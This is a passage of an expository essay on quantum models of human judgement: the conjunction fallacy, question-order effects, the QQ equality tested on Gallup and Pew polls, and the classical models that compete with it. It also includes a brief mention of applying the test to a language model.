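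Some experiments outside physics exclude each other. Anyone who strikes a match today can never find out whether it would have lit next year. A classical agent can suppose that the match has a hidden state, dry or damp, and use one joint distribution for both results. She can also price each bet as conditional on its test taking place, as Koopman and Ballentine recommended for electrons. For qubits, quantum theory adds a limit on how the prices for separate experiments may combine, but the evidence for that limit comes from laboratory experiments, and nobody has found a similar law for matches.

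A classical Bayesian agent can account for the order of two questions by adding the event "A came before B" and giving each order its own probabilities. Wang and Busemeyer (2013) acknowledge this in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, but object that it only redescribes the findings afterwards and does not constrain them. Their objection shows that the agent's model predicts little, but not that her beliefs are incoherent.

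Quantum formulas can still be useful to a classical reasoner as hypotheses about whatever she is studying. A pollster might think that answering one question disturbs people's views on the next in a way that a quantum formula describes well. She can give this hypothesis a weight, as Alice and Bob did with the two candidate states for their source, and update it by Bayes' rule. *Comparison of quantum and bayesian inference models* (Busemeyer, 2009) finds that a quantum rule of inference differs from Bayes' rule mainly when one way of gathering evidence disturbs another, and argues that this often happens with human judgements. But the disturbance occurs in the people who answer, and the pollster's beliefs about them can remain classical.

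Yukalov and Sornette (2016), in *Quantum probability and quantum decision making*, want a single theory that covers both quantum measurements and human decisions, with classical decision theory as a special case. They deny that the Lüders rule gives conditional probabilities. When each answer corresponds to a single line, the rule makes the probability of A given B equal to the probability of B given A, which is not true of conditional probabilities in general. They also claim, mistakenly, that the rule gives only 0 or 1 for commuting events. In the horse race, "Ash won" and "Cedar lost" commute, and the rule gives Ash a probability of 0.625 if Cedar lost.

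Their own theory assigns a separate space to each question and another to the decision-maker's internal state. Projections on separate spaces commute, so the definite answers to two questions have an ordinary joint distribution at any one moment. Any quantum effects must come from elsewhere, such as the changes between one answer and the next.

### Beliefs as directions in a space

The psychologist Jerome Busemeyer and the computer scientist Peter Bruza set out the best-known quantum model of judgement in a 2012 textbook. In their model, a unit vector represents a person's beliefs, and a subspace represents each possible answer to a question. The Born rule gives the probability of each answer. Once the person answers, the Lüders rule projects the vector onto the subspace for that answer.

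The model's most famous application is to the *conjunction fallacy*. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave people a description of a woman named Linda that made her sound like a feminist. People typically judged "Linda is a feminist and a bank teller" more likely than "Linda is a bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

Busemeyer and Wang (2015), in *Quantum Cognition*, give a two-dimensional example in which "bank teller" has a probability of 0.02 and "feminist, then bank teller" has a probability of 0.09. Suppose the belief vector is 10 degrees from the "feminist" line, which is 72 degrees from the "bank teller" line, so that the belief vector is 82 degrees from "bank teller". Squaring the cosines gives these values:

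- Bank teller, judged directly: 0.02.
- Feminist, then bank teller: 0.97 × 0.095 ≈ 0.09.
- Not a feminist, then bank teller: 0.03 × 0.90 ≈ 0.03.

The two indirect routes add up to 0.12, which exceeds the direct value of 0.02 by 0.10. The interference term is therefore −0.10.

The account depends on treating "and" as a sequence of judgements, because in quantum logic "feminist and bank teller" would be the impossible event, just as "Z up and X plus" is. It also depends on the order of the judgements, since someone who considered the job first would give the pair a probability of 0.02 × 0.095, or about 0.002, and would not commit the fallacy.

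Busemeyer and his colleagues also looked for interference directly, in an experiment where participants saw pictures of faces and decided whether to attack or withdraw from each one. In one condition, they first classified the face as a "good guy" or a "bad guy". For faces that were more likely to be bad, participants attacked 69% of the time without classifying them first. When they did classify first, they attacked 63% of the faces they called bad and 41% of those they called good, for an overall rate of 59%.

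No mixture of 63% and 41% can give 69%, so the result refutes a model in which people silently classify each face and then act on the classification exactly as they would after stating it. But it doesn't refute classical probability, for the reason Koopman and Ballentine gave. The two conditions are different experiments, and having to state a classification may change what people do next.

### The QQ equality

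The parameters of such models can often be adjusted to fit the data. One prediction has no parameters to adjust. Suppose pollsters ask two yes-or-no questions, and let A and B be the projections for "yes". The *quantum question equality*, or QQ equality, follows in three steps:

1. If question A comes first, the operator for "yes" to both is ABA.
2. The operator for "no" to both is (1 − A)(1 − B)(1 − A), which expands to 1 − A − B + AB + BA − ABA.
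3. The sum of the two is 1 − A − B + AB + BA, which stays the same when A and B change places.

The probability of giving the same answer to both questions is therefore the same in both orders:

P(A yes, B yes) + P(A no, B no) = P(B yes, A yes) + P(B no, A no).

The derivation does not depend on the state or the number of dimensions. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) confirms that the equality holds automatically in every quantum model that uses projections. Individual probabilities can still depend on the order.

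Wang and Busemeyer tested the equality on a Gallup poll from September 1997. Half of the 1,002 respondents said whether they thought Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and then answered the same question about Al Gore. The other half answered in the opposite order. The proportions below are for the 879 people who answered yes or no to both questions.

| Answers | Clinton first | Gore first | Difference |
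|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 0.490 | 0.563 | +0.073 |
| No to both | 0.289 | 0.213 | −0.076 |
| Same answer to both | 0.779 | 0.776 | −0.003 |
| Yes to Clinton only | 0.045 | 0.026 | −0.019 |
| Yes to Gore only | 0.177 | 0.199 | +0.022 |

Clinton's approval rose from 53% to 59% when the question about him came second instead of first, while Gore's fell from 76% to 67%. But the proportion of people who gave the same answer to both questions hardly changed.

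In 2014 Wang, Tyler Solloway, Richard Shiffrin and Busemeyer published a much larger test in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci, 2015) lists its 72 data sets, which came from 66 Pew Research Center surveys from 2001 to 2011, four Gallup surveys and two laboratory experiments, with a median of 741 people each. In each survey, a random half of the sample answered the questions in one order and the rest in the other. The test included every available Pew survey from that period that had varied the order of two questions, so the Pew surveys weren't selected for showing an effect.

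Costello and Watts reproduce the main results in *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning*. The equality predicts that if one question order increases the share of people who answer yes to both questions, it reduces the share who answer no to both by the same amount. Across the 72 data sets, the two changes correlated at −0.82, or −0.73 without the two most extreme cases. Over the 66 Pew surveys, the order effects differed significantly from zero (p = 0.0004), but the deviations from the equality did not (p = 0.46).

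Many of these surveys test the equality only weakly, because the deviation cannot exceed the order effect, and only 17 of the 72 data sets had an order effect above 0.10. In those 17, however, the deviations stayed small even where the order effects were large, which is good evidence for a prediction with no adjustable parameters.

The 2013 paper includes a case where the prediction clearly fails. Gallup had asked whether the baseball players Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson should be eligible for the Hall of Fame. The probability of answering the two questions differently was 0.34 in one order and 0.19 in the other, a highly significant gap. Wang and Busemeyer explain that the interviewers described each player's gambling scandal before asking about him, so the preceding question was not the only thing that changed the respondents' state of mind. This explanation is reasonable, and the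 derivation assumes that nothing else intervenes.

### Classical models that fit

*Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* (2021) asks whether classical probability can describe order effects without contrived models. A simple model shows that it can at least reproduce the equality. Suppose that a person answering the second question repeats the first answer with probability r, and otherwise gives an independent opinion. If a and b are the chances of "yes" when each question comes first, the probability of two different answers is

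(1 − r) × [a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)].

Exchanging a and b leaves this unchanged, so the QQ equality holds exactly. Kang (2026) proves this in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* and shows that the model also produces order effects.

For the Clinton–Gore poll, r has to be about 0.54 to match the proportion of different answers. The model then predicts that Clinton's approval rises by 12 points when his question comes second and that Gore's falls by 12, but the observed changes were 5 and 9. It also implies that answers always move towards each other, but in another Gallup poll, Newt Gingrich's approval was lower than Bob Dole's, and the gap widened when each man's question came second. According to Kang, Wang's team had already tested a version of the model in which order effects are proportional to the difference between the two questions' approval rates.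 The correlation across the surveys was only 0.04.

Kellen, Singmann and Batchelder (2018), in *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments*, defend a wider class of repeat-choice models. These models predict that the equality holds exactly or is very likely to hold, and they fit the 2014 data about as well as the quantum model does. Kellen and his co-authors argue that analysing totals treats all respondents as alike, which can lead researchers to wrongly reject a true repeat-choice model. Kang proves that if several groups each satisfy the equality, so does any mixture of them with the same proportions in both orders. The quantum model deserves credit for predicting the equality in advance, but other models can also produce it.

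Costello and Watts propose a different rival explanation, in which people estimate a probability by counting remembered cases and make random errors. If they misread each case with probability d, their average estimate of a true probability p is (1 − 2d)p + d. Classical probability requires P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) to be zero, and people's estimates should also average zero here because the errors cancel. Classical probability also requires P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A) to be zero, but here the estimates should average d. Experiments have found both patterns.

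Costello and Watts conclude that the quantum model cannot explain these results. If people consider the two questions in the same order for "and" as for "or", the first sum in the quantum model equals the interference term, which is −0.10 for Linda. Without that term, the model cannot produce the conjunction fallacy. The noise model also has a weakness, since it reproduces the QQ equality only with an additional assumption about how one question primes the answer to the next.

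### Reciprocity and repeated questions

Boyer-Kassem and his co-authors tested the simplest quantum models, in which each answer is a single line. These models obey the symmetry that Yukalov and Sornette objected to, so four conditional probabilities have to be equal. In the Clinton–Gore poll they are far apart:

| Second answer, given the first | Probability |
|---|---|
| Yes to Gore, after yes to Clinton | 0.92 |
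| No to Gore, after no to Clinton | 0.62 |
| Yes to Clinton, after yes to Gore | 0.74 |
| No to Clinton, after no to Gore | 0.89 |

Sixty-five of the 72 data sets failed at least one comparison of this kind after correction for multiple tests. The other seven showed no order effect, so they did not need a quantum model. Two-dimensional pictures of opinions are therefore only illustrations. The test does not rule out models that represent an answer as a plane or a larger subspace, but these models have more parameters and are harder to refute.

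The same three researchers tested quantum models of the Linda problem in *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy* (2016). Defenders of the quantum account use the same models for the fallacy and for question order, so the models should also predict what happens when people answer the two questions about Linda one after the other. The researchers were the first to run this experiment, and they concluded that the models fail. The Psychonomic Society's *Disentangling our inner Schrödinger* describes more favourable results from James Yearsley and Jennifer Trueblood, whose participants showed both order effects and conjunction fallacies when judging how likely a candidate was to win a presidential nomination. The quantum model predicts that the two occur together, but this result does not rule out other explanations for either.

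The projection model also has trouble when an interviewer asks about A, then B, then A again. If the projections for A and B don't commute, answering B makes the answer to A uncertain again. In Wang and Busemeyer's illustration, the lines for Clinton and Gore are 45 degrees apart, so half of those who said yes to both would say no to Clinton the second time. Most people presumably remember what they said a minute ago. Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues, including Busemeyer, proved in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* (2014) that the projection model cannot combine order effects with answers that people always repeat.

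Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, tested whether people always repeat their answers. They asked 325 participants questions in the order A, B, A on 12 sets of issues, and reported that the answers supported the quantum prediction. Khrennikov (2023), in *Open systems, quantum probability and logic for quantum-like modeling*, replies that this is the only such experiment and that other researchers have criticised its design. *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision* (2025), which Busemeyer co-wrote, accepts that some participants change their answers and others repeat them.

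*Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology* (Ozawa and Khrennikov, 2019) solves the problem by giving up the Lüders rule. The probabilities of the outcomes do not determine how a device changes the system, as explained in the section on updating. A *quantum instrument* specifies both, and Ozawa and Khrennikov construct instruments that combine order effects, repeated answers and the QQ equality. The 2025 paper instead adds a memory of earlier answers to the model.

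Both repairs weaken the original case for the quantum model. Generalised measurements can violate the QQ equality, so a theory that allows any instrument no longer predicts it, and the modeller has to choose an instrument that satisfies it. A memory explains in the ordinary way why people repeat an earlier answer, but repeat-choice models also rely on this tendency.

### The newest tests

Recent studies have not settled whether quantum or classical models better explain order effects. Burns, Pothos and White (2025), in *Dwelling on the Bad*, reanalysed three published studies of these effects and ran two new experiments. In all of them, people gave negative items more weight than positive ones, a pattern that both kinds of model have to fit.

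*Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition*, published in 2026, states that studies of attitudes, perception and memory corroborate the QQ equality, but the evidence is not uniform. In *Perceptions of document relevance*, an earlier experiment on how people judge search results, four of the five topics showed an order effect. The equality held for only two of these four, although the samples were small.

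Kang's 2026 study applied the test to a language model, treating the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" as if they were survey proportions. For 17 of 18 question pairs in one format and 7 of 8 in another, the model gave almost all the probability to one answer. Changing the labels for "yes" and "no" altered several results, so the test was inconclusive.

### Why a good fit would not be enough

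Busemeyer and Wang state in their 2015 review that a quantum formula's fit to opinion polls is not evidence about the physics of the brain, and Khrennikov separates "quantum-like" models from theories of quantum processes in neurons. He defends the quantum-like models as useful, without claiming that classical models are impossible. The physicist Anton Zeilinger once asked him why the right formalism should be exactly that of quantum mechanics and not some generalisation of it, a question that none of the surveys answers.

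The polls do not show the kind of contextuality found in Bell tests. In a Bell test, Alice's probabilities stay the same whatever Bob measures, but in a poll, hearing the first question may change a respondent's answer to the second. Ehtibar Dzhafarov and Janne Kujala devised a criterion that allows for such direct influence. Kang shows that for two questions asked in both orders, an ordinary joint distribution with direct influences can account for the answers unless the deviation from the QQ equality exceeds the sum of the two order effects. For Clinton and Gore, the deviation is 0.003 and the sum is 0.148. Even for Rose and Jackson, the figures are 0.151 and 0.250. The deviation is zero when the equality holds exactly, so the better the polls fit this quantum prediction, the more certain it is that a classical model exists.

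A good fit would not make the judgements rational either. Suppose a bettor prices a $1 ticket on "Linda is a feminist and a bank teller" at $0.09 and a $1 ticket on "Linda is a bank teller" at $0.02, as in the quantum example. A bookie sells her the first ticket and buys the second from her. She is down seven cents and can never recover them, because whenever her ticket pays $1, she owes the bookie $1 on his. The refunds that protect someone who bets on incompatible measurements do not help her, because the facts about Linda settle both tickets.

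Khrennikov, once an opponent of QBism, now thinks it may be the best interpretation for quantum models of decisions. But QBists offer the Born rule as advice for betting on quantum measurements, whereas the quantum model of the Linda problem describes bets that lose money.

*Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition* goes further and denies that order effects are biases to be corrected. This is fair for some polls. "Honest and trustworthy" has no exact standard, and someone who has just thought about Gore may reasonably compare Clinton with him. A classical reasoner can accept that the first question changed what the second one meant to her, and assign different probabilities to the two versions of the second question.
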